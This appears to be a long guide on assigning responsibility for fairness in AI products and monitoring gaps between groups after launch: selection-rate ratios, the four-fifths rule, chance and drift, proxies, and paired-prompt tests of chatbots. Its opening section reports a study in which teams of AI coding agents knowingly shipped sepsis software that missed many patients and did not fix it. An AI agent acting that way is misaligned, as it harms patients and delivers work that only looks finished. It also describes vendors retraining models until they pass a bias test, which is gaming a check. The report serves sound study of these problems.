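In one task, the team had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to treat at least 95% of the patients who had sepsis and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no software could do both. The researchers wanted to know which goal the agents would sacrifice.

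Teams sacrificed the patients more readily than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built the software than when one agent did. With the weakest two models, the difference was 5 points or less. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the code. They were less likely to run the finished software on real data and, when they saw that it was missing patients, less likely to try to fix it.

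Srinivasan and colleagues then tried different ways of assigning responsibility. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to take concerns to the project manager. In a third version, the project manager named one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 points across the five models, slightly more than the 24 points by which a single agent beat an ordinary team.

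This is almost exactly what the argument for a named owner predicts, since making one agent responsible helped a lot while making everyone responsible did little. In the second task, the agents built a system to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Naming a safety lead improved the safety score there by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. The most reliable approach on both tasks was to name a lead and also have the project manager write down what safety required, which added 32 points on the sepsis task and 8.5 on the news task.

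We can't infer much about people from this study. The safety lead was a copy of the same model as its colleagues, and it had no other full-time job, no promotion to worry about and no friendships on the team to protect. Developers train these agents to follow instructions closely, so an agent assigned to be safety lead will probably do the job, whereas an engineer named as champion may stop after a month. The agents were also building something new, not monitoring it after launch, and the researchers measured missed patients and misinformation, not gaps between groups.

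Even taken at face value, the result does not support the champion role as companies usually define it. The safety lead that succeeded could rewrite anyone's code, whereas a champion advises and escalates. That is closer to the version in which coders took their concerns to the project manager, which didn't work. A company should not cite this experiment in support of a role that lacks the safety lead's authority.

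### Whether everyone else stops caring

The main objection to naming an owner is that it lets everyone else forget about fairness. If product managers already think less about it because the company has an ethics team, they may think about it even less when the responsible person is on their own team. A designer who might have asked whether a form confuses older applicants may now assume that the champion has thought of it. Naming an owner would then shift the diffusion of responsibility without reducing it.

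Smith and colleagues lean toward this view. They write that the challenge is more to foster "an environment of collective responsibility" than to decide which single person, role or team is responsible. The worry is practical as well as moral, because a champion depends on her colleagues to tell her what they have changed. If they stop thinking about fairness, they will stop telling her, and she will lose the advantage of being in the team.

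None of the experiments settles whether naming one person makes the rest of the team care less, and Rigby and colleagues did not measure this. They did check one Meta programmer's objection that assigning reviewers by name would take time away from other reviews. Reviews that already had a named person took no longer than before, which is mildly reassuring about people's time.

But a company can name someone for a task without making her the only person who has to care. On the screening team, the champion would be responsible only for comparing the tool's recommendation rates every month and reporting what she finds. The engineer who changes the score needed for a recommendation would still have to tell her, and the product manager would still have to decide what to do about a gap. Smith and colleagues themselves cite a 2022 study of German AI start-ups, by Sloane and Zakrzewski, in which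 ethical practices succeeded when staff treated them as both an individual and a collective responsibility. They add that German companies have a tradition of group decisions that other countries may lack. They also warn that making product teams accountable without defining roles or changing incentives will probably reproduce the confusion it was meant to fix.

The reply is strongest where nobody is doing the task. Most of the people in the survey had never tested for bias, and where no one tests, naming an owner can't cause anyone to stop. The reply is weaker for a team in which three or four people already run their own checks and argue about the results. If the manager gives the whole job to one of them, the others may well stop, leaving one person to notice what several used to look for.

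## What to measure after launch: gaps between groups, drift and chance

A champion who compares the screening tool's recommendation rates between groups every month will nearly always find a difference, but most of these differences will mean nothing. She can't identify the ones that matter from the rates alone, because they don't show who was qualified or how much the rates vary by chance.

### Two ways to measure a gap

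In a hypothetical example, 5,000 people from group A and 500 from group B apply to a company for sales assistant jobs over six months, and 40% of each group are qualified. We assume that the company knows everyone's group, which in practice it often doesn't, and that reviewers have worked out who was qualified.

The selection-rate ratio compares how often the tool recommends people from each group, qualified or not:

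> selection-rate ratio = (share of group B recommended) ÷ (share of group A recommended)

A ratio of 1 means that the two rates are equal. The true positive rate leaves out the unqualified applicants. It is the share of qualified people whom the tool recommends, and the gap is the difference between the groups:

> difference in true positive rate = (qualified people recommended ÷ all qualified people, in group A) − (the same fraction in group B)

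A difference of zero means that a qualified person has the same chance in either group. Both measures need a yes-or-no result, so neither suits a product that writes text.

Here is how the tool does at launch and six months later, if it also recommends a fifth of the unqualified applicants in each group throughout:

| | At launch | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people recommended, group A | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) |
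| Qualified people recommended, group B | 156 of 200 (78%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Qualified people recommended, both groups | 1,756 of 2,200 (79.8%) | 1,740 of 2,200 (79.1%) |
| Difference in true positive rate | 2 points | 10 points |
| Everyone recommended, group A | 2,200 of 5,000 (44%) | 2,200 of 5,000 (44%) |
| Everyone recommended, group B | 216 of 500 (43.2%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.98 | 0.91 |

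The gap between qualified people in the two groups has grown from 2 points to 10, but the overall rate has fallen by only about 0.7 points. Group B's rate fell by 8 points, but only one in eleven qualified applicants belongs to that group. An engineer who monitors only the overall rate would see nothing wrong. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) gives a similar example, in which pay rises for one group of workers as the gender pay gap narrows. A model's performance on that group changes a lot, while its overall performance barely changes.

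The selection-rate ratio does little better here, falling to 0.91, which few people would find alarming. Now suppose the tool also starts recommending 80 of group B's unqualified applicants instead of 60. The group's recommendation rate returns to 44% and the ratio to exactly 1, although the tool still rejects 60 of the group's 200 qualified applicants. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, object that no test comparing selection rates takes account of whether the selections were correct.

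A ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. In one of Raghavan and Kim's examples, an employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.75. Another hires 90% and 73%, which gives a ratio of 0.81. The second employer has the better ratio, though its gap is 17 percentage points and the first employer's is half a percentage point.

The difference in true positive rate also has weaknesses. It doesn't count the extra unqualified people from group B, and an employer might care about them. The bigger weakness is that somebody has to decide who counts as qualified. If the company defines qualified applicants as those who resemble the people its customers hired before, the calculation leaves out good applicants who don't, and the gap can be zero even when the tool rejects all of them.

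So the two measures can disagree, and a team has to decide in advance which one matters more for its product. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, an overview of a field where the true positive rate is called sensitivity, treats this as a policy choice, because the trade-offs in intensive care differ from those in routine screening. For the job-screening tool, there is a good case for using both. The ratio takes little work and can be ready every month, while the true positive rate takes much more work to measure but is closer to what most people mean by fair treatment.

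### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the selection-rate ratio is 0.8, which the researchers applied to 4 million job applications in the 2026 hiring study. *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009) traces it to a panel of 32 professionals that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971. Four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against discrimination at work.

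In the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, the agencies called the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" for keeping their attention on serious discrepancies, not a legal definition of discrimination. The text of the rule, as published by the EEOC (2024), has exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still count against an employer if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. Courts have mostly taken the same approach. Raghavan and Kim explain that a court may find disparate impact (a practice that falls more heavily on one group, whatever the employer intended) when the ratio is above four-fifths, and may not find it when the ratio is below.

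In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion dated 9 June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results without regard to likely intent. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC and Labor Department officials disagree and object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

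The opinion did not repeal the guidelines, which were still in effect when it appeared. In July, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to rescind them, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. By October the proposal had reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations in July.

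In late 2026, the rule was federal guidance that the responsible agency was trying to withdraw. Even if the guidance were withdrawn, private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring cases over unequal results, because disparate impact is part of Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act, according to National Law Review. Some states and cities are adding requirements, including bias audits of automated hiring tools. The Justice Department's opinion treats changes made to alter the racial balance as intentional discrimination, which makes such changes riskier. A team that finds a gap should talk to a lawyer before it adjusts anyone's score by group.

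Champions can still use 0.8 as a convenient trigger for looking more closely, but it is a poor pass mark, partly because of how vendors use it. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who test a new model for differences in selection rates, remove the data that contribute to them, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. A model that passes on the tenth attempt may fit the applicants it was tested on better than it fits the next set.

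### How much of a gap is chance

The 200 qualified people from group B who happened to apply in those six months are not the only ones who could have. A different 200 would have produced a slightly different count, even if the tool had treated them in exactly the same way. The standard error estimates how much the gap would vary for this reason:

> standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 2,000 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200) = 0.034, or 3.4 points

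A 95% interval extends about two standard errors (more precisely, 1.96) on either side of the measured gap. For the 10-point gap, it runs from about 3 points to about 17. If the team repeated the exercise many times with new applicants, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true gap. This interval is well above zero, so the tool probably does treat qualified people in group B worse, though the true gap could be only a third as large as the measured one.

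Almost all of the uncertainty comes from group B, because it is so much smaller. Suppose only 50 qualified people from group B had applied, and the tool had recommended 35 of them. The rate is still 70% and the gap still 10 points, but the interval now runs from about −3 to 23. The champion can't rule out a gap of zero or one of 20 points, so it would be a mistake to report that the tool passed.

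Showing that a gap has grown is also harder than showing that one exists. The 2-point gap at launch had an interval from about −4 to 8 points. The 8-point increase combines the uncertainty of both measurements, so its interval is wider, from about −1 to 17. The champion therefore has good evidence of a gap now, but not quite enough to be confident that it has grown since launch. If she assumes that something changed in the past six months, she may spend weeks searching recent updates for a fault that was there from the start.

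Under the federal guidelines, an employer whose figures are too small to be reliable can look at a longer period, or at how the same procedure worked in similar circumstances elsewhere. The screening team could combine applicants for sales assistant jobs at several shops. But it shouldn't combine them with applicants for finance jobs, because opposite patterns can cancel out, as they did in earlier research on the hiring vendor's data.

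In very large samples, by contrast, a gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 100,000 qualified applicants in each group and true positive rates around 80%, a gap of half a percentage point would be statistically significant, but hardly anyone would delay a release over it. It helps to decide before looking at the data how big a gap has to be to matter.

### False alarms

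One comparison is rarely enough. If the team compares four pairs of groups in each of five types of job, it has 20 checks to do. Suppose it treats a gap as real whenever the 95% interval excludes zero. Even if the tool is perfectly fair, each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that all 20 come out clean is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. (This assumes that the checks are independent. Checks that share applicants are not, so the true figure will differ somewhat.)

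If a champion raises a false alarm most times she runs the checks, people will soon stop listening to her. She could avoid this by requiring stronger evidence. In their study of surgical patients, Davis and colleagues reported results at the 1% level instead of the usual 5% because they were running so many tests. With 20 checks, the 1% level reduces the chance of at least one false alarm to 18%. The Bonferroni correction is stricter. It divides the 5% by the number of checks, so each of the 20 must meet a 0.25% level, which reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 5%.

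But she will miss more real gaps with the stricter check. If the true gap is 10 points and the groups are the size of those in the table, an ordinary check will find it about 85% of the time, compared with only about half the time for a check at the 0.25% level.

Testing again is often better. If the first check raises an alarm, the team reviews a fresh sample of the same size and acts only if the gap shows up again. A fair tool has a 5% chance of failing each check, so it fails both 0.25% of the time, the same as under the strict standard. But a tool with a real 10-point gap now fails both about 71% of the time. The team pays for the second sample only after an alarm. The team can cut false alarms further by naming two or three main comparisons in advance and treating the rest as leads to follow up.

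#### Adding up small gaps

Checking every month multiplies the number of tests again. Suppose the tool recommends 44% of people in each group, and 83 people from group B apply in a typical month. By chance alone, the selection-rate ratio will fall below 0.8 in about 6% of months, or once every year and a half. A gap that grows slowly, however, may never stand out in any one month.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method from factory quality control, deals with both problems. The champion chooses a gap she will tolerate, say 3 points. Each month she subtracts that from the measured gap and adds the result to a running total, which she resets to zero if it turns negative. She investigates when the total passes a limit, say 10. If the recommendation rate for group B is lower by 2, 5, 4, 6, 5 and 7 points in six successive months, the total goes 0, 2, 3, 6, 8, 12 and passes the limit in the sixth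 month, although no single month stood out.

The limits determine how often the alarm goes off by chance. With these settings, and ten times as many applicants from group A as from group B, a fair tool would trigger a false alarm roughly once every two and a half years. A real gap of 4 points, like the one in the table, would trigger the alarm after about six months on average. Lowering the limits would catch the gap sooner but produce more false alarms.

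The method is fairly new to fairness monitoring. *KAISEN* (2026), which applies it to gaps between groups of patients, found little earlier work of this kind in medicine and describes its own work as a first probe, far from a validated tool. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a larger trial, with 21 combinations of model and dataset. Each model had already received engineers' usual fairness corrections, and the experimenters then simulated a gradual return of unfairness.

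The monitor flagged nine of the 21 almost immediately, because the correction had never brought their gap below the limit of 0.1. It flagged five more seven or eight steps into the simulated change. It never flagged the other seven. In one of those, the gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13, but it didn't stay over the limit long enough to build up a large total. Since the experimenters chose the size of each change, these counts don't show how often a monitor would catch real drift. But a running total is slow by design and can miss a short spike, so an ordinary threshold is worth keeping as well.

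### What makes a gap change

Some changes come from the people who use the product. When the hospital chain signs up, the tool starts scoring nurses, and it may have learned from data on shop workers to give lower scores to people with gaps in their employment history. If more of the qualified nurses in one group have taken time off to care for children, that group's true positive rate will drop.

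Data feeds change too, often without any decision by the team. For example, a customer might redesign its application form and make the field for overseas qualifications optional. The tool then receives a blank for many applicants who trained abroad and treats it as no qualification. Overall accuracy may hardly change, because most applicants never used that field.

The team causes other changes itself when it updates the model or moves the score needed for a recommendation. Moving that threshold can create a gap between groups even if the model stays the same. Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, but group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower, a small difference. A threshold that lets through half of group A lets through 42% of group B, a ratio of 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. If a customer wants a shorter list and the team raises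 the threshold until only 16% of group A get through, 11.5% of group B do, and the ratio drops to about 0.73, which fails the rule. Raghavan and Kim worry that a company could instead pick a threshold that equalises the rates while the underlying ranking still favours one group.

#### Studies that followed fairness over years

The most detailed evidence on how gaps change over a long period is still Davis and colleagues' study of surgical patients. It also shows that two measures can favour different groups. In the 2013 test data, the model for unplanned readmission was about 10 percentage points more accurate for women than for men. But its true positive rate was 14 points lower for women, so it missed a larger share of the women who were readmitted. For pneumonia, the true positive rate was 18 points lower for women, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 34 points. The interval is wide, even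 though the study drew on a national health system, because few of the patients were women and few patients get pneumonia.

Over the following decade, the gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three original models. The researchers also ran versions that they recalibrated whenever the predictions for patients as a whole started to go wrong. They recalibrated the model predicting deaths twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Recalibration brought the accuracy gap for readmission back to nearly its original size, undid part of the widening for deaths and had no effect on the widening for pneumonia.

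The gaps between racial groups were more stable, with one exception. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, with a steeper decline for Black patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups, but the gap between them remained.

The pneumonia model also shows that a model can become fairer by one measure while becoming less fair by another. The original model's gap in accuracy between women and men was growing, while its gap in calibration was shrinking. Calibration is how well predicted risks match what happens, so about 5% of the patients given a 5% risk should fall ill. Recalibrating the model helped men more than women, which undid the narrowing of the calibration gap. Davis and colleagues think this is probably because the data contained ten times as many operations on men as on women, so a correction for the average patient would mostly be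 a correction for men.

*Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) describes models that predict who will be unemployed for a long time, a kind of problem public employment services face. Researchers repeatedly trained and tested the models as the data changed, keeping the model type and settings the same. Judged by overall performance alone, the models could have stayed in use without concern. The researchers also recommend checking fairness measures for each group, because changes there can matter in practice.

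Together with Liu's work on property tax, these studies make it hard to defend testing only once, at launch. They are less help in deciding how often to test. All of them used old records, two of the three concern models that nobody was using to make decisions, and none is about hiring. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, an earlier paper on medical AI, listed unanswered questions for researchers and policymakers, including how to test for fairness drift and when it should lead a hospital to pause a tool. Davis and colleagues' call for new methods suggests that these questions were still open in 2025.

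### Finding out who was qualified

A hospital eventually learns which patients got pneumonia, whatever the model predicted. The makers of the screening tool, however, can at most hear how the people it recommended did in interviews. Nobody interviews the people it rejected, so nobody finds out which of them were qualified.

If the team calculates the true positive rate only from the applicants whom recruiters saw, the rate will be 100% for both groups, because the tool recommended every qualified person among them. To get a useful figure, someone has to review a sample that includes applicants the tool rejected.

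The reviewers should be people who know the job, such as experienced recruiters. They read each application without seeing the tool's score or, if possible, anything that reveals the applicant's group, and mark it as qualified or not. The team then checks which of the qualified applicants the tool recommended. Two reviewers should read some of the same applications, because if they often disagree about who is qualified, the measured gap between groups will be partly noise. Even careful reviewers may share the prejudices that shaped the original data, and agreement between them won't reveal that.

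To save effort, the team might review equal numbers of recommended and rejected applicants, but then it has to adjust the figures. Six months after launch, the tool recommended 200 people from group B and rejected 300. Suppose the reviewers read 100 applications from each set and find 70 qualified people among the recommended and 20 among the rejected. Each recommended application in the sample stands for two, and each rejected one for three, so the tool recommended 140 qualified people and rejected 60, a true positive rate of 70%. Without the adjustment, the team would divide 70 by 90, get a rate of 78%, as good as at launch, and miss the decline.

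The team can also avoid reviewing all 5,500 applications by reading all 500 from group B and a random 1,000 from group A. It should find about 200 qualified people in group B and 400 in group A. The interval around a 10-point gap would then be about 2.5 to 17.5 points, only slightly wider than before. At five minutes per application, this is still 125 hours of work for one type of job. A champion with another full-time job can organise the reading but would need other people to do it.

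Between reviews, the scores can warn of a problem earlier and with less work, since the tool produces one for every applicant immediately. *FairCanary* (2021) proposes tracking how a model's predictions are spread within each group and treating it as a sign of unfairness if the groups start to diverge. Divergence is a good reason to bring the next review forward, but calling it a sign of unfairness is perhaps too strong, because the scores would also diverge if one group's applicants had become better qualified.

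### A monitoring schedule for the screening tool

The schedule below combines these checks. The intervals are a matter of judgement, and a tool with fewer applicants would need longer ones. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers could assess the effect of a selection procedure once a year and leave out any group that made up less than 2% of the relevant labour force. An annual check is too infrequent for software that the team may change every fortnight.

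| What to measure | How often | What triggers an extra check | Does it need someone who knows the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of blank or unusual entries in each data field, by group | Weekly, automatically | A sudden rise in one group | To trace the cause, yes |
| Spread of scores, by group | Monthly, automatically | The groups move apart two months in a row | To interpret it, yes |
| Selection-rate ratio, by type of job | Monthly | The ratio falls below 0.8, or the running total passes its limit | To decide which jobs belong together, yes |
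| Difference in true positive rate, from a reviewed sample | Every six months | The 95% interval for a main comparison excludes zero; review a fresh sample | To define "qualified", yes; recruiters can do the reading |
| Recommendation rates before and after a change | At every model update, moved threshold, new data feed or new kind of customer | Any clear change in one group; after a model update, bring the six-monthly review forward | Yes, throughout |
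| Figures for groups too small for the checks above | Yearly, combining twelve months of data | The interval excludes zero, or is too wide to rule out a large gap | No, except to choose the groups |
| The list of groups and types of job to compare | Yearly | A complaint, or a customer in a new line of business | Yes |

Much of this is arithmetic that a central analyst could do, or that software could run every night. Product knowledge matters most in the row about changes. A central analyst can see that recommendations for one group fell in March, but may not know that a customer redesigned its application form in late February.

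In the example, the ratio over the whole six months is 0.91, well above 0.8. Group B has so few applicants that a single month's ratio would fall below 0.8 about one month in five, but the champion could conclude little from one such month because a fair tool has them too. The running total would take about six months on average to detect the fall from 43.2% to 40%. The six-monthly review would show a 10-point gap among qualified people, and a second sample would probably confirm it. By then the tool would have turned away 60 qualified people from group B in this one type of job, 16 more than at launch. If the redesigned form was the cause, a champion who had logged the redesign and compared the blank entries that week could have taken the problem to someone with the authority to fix it before most of those people applied.

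## Monitoring when group data are missing or the product generates text

The champion on the screening team could calculate a gap between groups A and B only because we assumed the company knew every applicant's group. Many companies don't have this information. If the company also adds an assistant that summarises applications for recruiters and answers applicants' questions, the assistant's output will contain no yes-or-no recommendations for her to count.

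### Why the data are missing

A screening tool can work without knowing anyone's sex, ethnicity or disability, so its designers may never have asked for this information. Some group data may also be missing because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of information on ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions and trade union membership, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out. Holding the data also carries risks. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), which describes how LinkedIn measures fairness by race and ethnicity, Osoba, He and colleagues warn that someone could identify individuals from supposedly anonymous results or later use the data to discriminate.

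Sometimes the data exist but the product team can't see them. An employer may ask applicants about their ethnicity on a voluntary form, keep the answers away from recruiters and never send them to the tool's vendor. On the vendor's company-wide dashboard, this looks the same as having no data. A champion who talks to the employer's staff may know about the form, but she would need the employer's agreement and a lawyer's advice to use the answers.

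### Asking users

A voluntary survey may get too few answers to measure a gap. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have given their race or ethnicity in its survey. If 6% of the screening tool's applicants answered, the champion would have data on about 12 of group B's 200 qualified applicants. The 95% interval around a 10-point gap would then run from about −17 to 37 points, which is too wide to show which group is at a disadvantage.

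A longer survey period would bring in more answers, but the people who answer may still differ from those who don't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically. Osoba and colleagues report that the corrected estimates showed the right direction of bias, but that its size was hard to estimate accurately. LinkedIn would also have had to recalibrate the correction for every AI system it tested.

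A champion can sometimes see who is missing from a survey, while a dashboard would show only the response rate. For example, if the survey appears only after someone submits an application, it will undercount blind applicants, because anyone who gave up when the form didn't work with their screen reader never sees it.

### How a proxy hides a gap

A proxy is information the team already has that correlates with group membership, such as language or region. Suppose the champion labels applicants as group B if they use the website in a particular language, and 95% of the people labelled A belong to group A, while 70% of those labelled B belong to group B. The tool recommends 80% of qualified people in group A and 70% in group B, as it did after six months.

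| | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Really in group A | 95% | 30% |
| Really in group B | 5% | 70% |
| Share recommended | 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 70% = 79.5% | 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 70% = 73% |

She measures a gap of 6.5 points instead of 10, because each label mixes the two groups. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with whom the tool recommends, the gap always shrinks by the same factor:

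> measured gap = true gap × (share of A labels that are right + share of B labels that are right − 1) = 10 × (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 6.5

If she knew both shares, she could divide 6.5 by 0.65 and recover the 10 points, but she would be less sure of the result. With 2,000 qualified people labelled A and 200 labelled B, the interval around the measured gap runs from about 0 to 13 points. She would need more than twice as many reviewed applications to be as confident as when she knew the real groups.

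The correction fails if the proxy's errors are related to the outcome. Suppose the proxy is the applicant's surname, and the tool marks down unfamiliar surnames. Of the 240 qualified people who really belong to group B, 100 have common surnames, so the proxy labels them A and the tool treats them as it treats group A, recommending 80. It recommends only 88 of the other 140. The true rate for group B is still 70%, but the measured gap is now 12 points, and dividing by 0.65 would raise it to more than 18.

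A company-wide dashboard would show 6.5 or 12, but not which situation the team is in. Someone who works on the tool can check whether the surname reaches the model. But she can't measure the proxy's accuracy without knowing the real group of at least a sample of applicants.

She may also realise that she doesn't need a proxy. If the tool rejects people who trained abroad, that is worth fixing whatever their ethnicity, and the team already has the field for overseas qualifications.

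### Estimating the group from names and addresses

LinkedIn combines its survey with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses US census tables to estimate how likely someone is to belong to each of six racial or ethnic groups. In a simplified example with two groups, 60% of people with the applicant's surname belong to group B. The applicant's postcode is home to 0.3% of everyone in group B and 0.1% of everyone in group A.

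> probability of group B = (0.60 × 0.003) ÷ (0.60 × 0.003 + 0.40 × 0.001) = 0.82

LinkedIn uses this estimate as a weight instead of turning it into a label. The applicant counts as 0.82 of a person in group B's average and 0.18 of a person in group A's. Someone with a fifty-fifty estimate counts equally towards both averages, and so provides no information about the gap between them. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that having many such people in a population will pull the measured gap towards zero.

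They report results for two systems in use. For one that ranks members, they combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a single group and found no statistically significant sign, in the top six ranks, that the system ranked them too low or too high. For the other, which recommends items to members, they compared the quality of the recommendations across all six groups, and the groups' confidence intervals overlapped.

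These results are reassuring, but the test could easily have missed a moderate gap. Uncertain estimates shrink the measured gaps, and LinkedIn counts a gap only if the intervals don't overlap. For two groups of equal size, the gap must be about 40% larger than a direct test of the difference would require. Combining three groups could also hide errors in opposite directions. The test also left out members outside the United States and in some states with stricter privacy laws. All six groups scored below 80% of the average for the system's full test data, so the members LinkedIn measured probably differed from the members it serves.

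The method depends on American census data, so it would not work for customers in France, and it estimates neither sex nor disability. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) adds that proxies and classifiers often introduce bias and legal problems. A champion can tell her colleagues which customers the method would leave out, but she shouldn't run it herself on a spreadsheet of applicants' names. At LinkedIn, the product team supplies the outcomes, a separate team supplies the estimates, and encryption prevents either team from seeing both the outcome and the estimate for any one person.

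### Measuring inequality without groups

A team can also measure how unequally the product serves individual users, without sorting them into groups. For a chat assistant, the team could calculate the share of each user's requests that succeed, then compare the worst-served tenth of users with the average. This needs no sensitive data and can reveal poor service to people whom no one had thought of as a group.

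Some of that inequality will be due to chance. If every user made ten requests and each had an 80% probability of success, the worst-served tenth of users would succeed only about 56% of the time. The team should compare its figure with what chance alone would produce. The measure also requires several results per person, so it doesn't suit a screening tool that gives each applicant a single yes or no.

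More seriously, the figure doesn't show who the people at the bottom are. A champion could read fifty of their conversations and notice that many mention a foreign degree, a pattern the company's analysts might not think to look for. She would need permission to read the conversations, and a fresh sample to check whether the pattern was real.

### When there is no decision to count

An assistant can answer the same question in hundreds of acceptable ways, so teams may be tempted to measure whatever a standard tool can measure. Deng and colleagues found that tools for responsible AI often don't suit particular products. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, cite earlier research in which practitioners altered their systems to fit a fairness toolkit's metrics, even when the metrics didn't apply. For example, a toolkit might score the assistant's replies for politeness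 when the applicants' problem is wrong answers about work permits. A champion who knows what applicants ask about is well placed to notice this mismatch.

The earlier measures still work for requests that have a right answer. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports tests of commercial voice models on spoken questions. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% correctly for speakers with a General American accent and 88.1% for those with a Mandarin accent, so the second group got wrong answers nearly twice as often.

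For everything else, the usual method is paired prompts. The team gives the product two inputs that are identical except for one detail, such as a name, and compares the outputs. Because the team chooses the detail, the team doesn't need to know anything about real users.

#### Apple's summaries

AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) describes a test of Apple Intelligence, which summarises messages and notifications on Apple devices. The researchers wrote 200 news stories in four versions that differed in the main character's ethnicity, and had the software summarise each version ten times. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the summaries mentioned the character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian.

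Counting these mentions takes little judgement, so the result is easy to trust. A recruiter who reads summaries like these would learn the ethnicity of most Asian applicants but of only about half the white applicants.

Another test used more than 70,000 short texts, each mentioning two people with different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. The software assigned the pronoun to one of them 77% of the time, and two-thirds of those guesses followed gender stereotypes, such as assuming that "she" was the nurse. The researchers wrote the texts themselves and ran them through Apple's tools for developers, so the percentages don't show how often such errors occur in real messages. A product team knows better than outsiders how common ambiguous messages are.

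#### Allowing for chance

A chatbot can give different answers to the same request, so one pair of differing answers is weak evidence of bias. In the OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) accounted for this variation by subtracting the differences that reversed a stereotype from those that matched it.

Suppose users ask for project ideas, and the chatbot suggests either engineering or education. If it suggests education to women 60% of the time and to men 50% of the time, then in 30% of random pairs of one woman and one man, the woman will get education and the man engineering (0.6 × 0.5). In another 20%, the reverse will happen (0.4 × 0.5). The net rate is the difference, 10%. If the chatbot suggested education to both groups 50% of the time, each pattern would appear in 25% of pairs and the net rate would be zero.

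Eloundou and colleagues took real requests to ChatGPT and generated new responses as if users with different names had sent them. Across a random sample of requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. For requests to write a story, it was above 2% for the oldest model. This difference would not show in an overall average, so somebody has to decide which tasks to test separately. On the screening team, a champion might choose career advice and help with cover letters.

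OpenAI still used a version of this test in 2026 for its GPT-5.6 models, with more than 600 prompts and only male and female names. It chose prompts that brought out a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and it divides the score by ten to estimate bias in ordinary use. That adjustment may not be right for a newer model, which could show bias on different prompts.

#### Verdicts that flip

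Some products that read text do produce decisions. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) examines language models that grade call-centre workers on questions such as whether they greeted the customer. In the study, 18 models graded 3,000 real transcripts and altered versions of them, with changes to details such as the worker's name or how polite the worker sounded. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Instructing the models to be fair helped only modestly.

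This flip rate counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't show which group is worse off. It may also include verdicts that would have changed if the model had graded the same transcript twice. A team that copies the method should also grade identical transcripts twice and subtract the rate at which those verdicts differ.

The largest effect, up to 16.4%, came from adding information about the worker's past performance. A champion may know that her product puts a candidate's previous scores at the top of every request to the model, and suggest removing them. She would still need an engineer to run thousands of pairs and the product manager to approve the change.

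#### Dialects and other ways of writing

Swapping names misses other differences between users, such as how they write. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, by asking it questions in several dialects of English. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in minority dialects, and typing errors made this worse. The researchers needed only the access an ordinary user has, so a champion could try something similar on her own product.

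It is hard to write pairs that differ only in dialect. Earlier studies used tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard English. Harvey and colleagues found that in more than 10% of the pairs, the original contained more swear words than the rewrite. A chatbot that responded badly to the original might have been reacting to the swearing. A champion who doesn't speak the dialect should ask people who speak it to check her pairs.

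### Who grades the answers

A grader has to judge whether one answer is worse than another. Human graders are slow and expensive, so most large tests use another language model.

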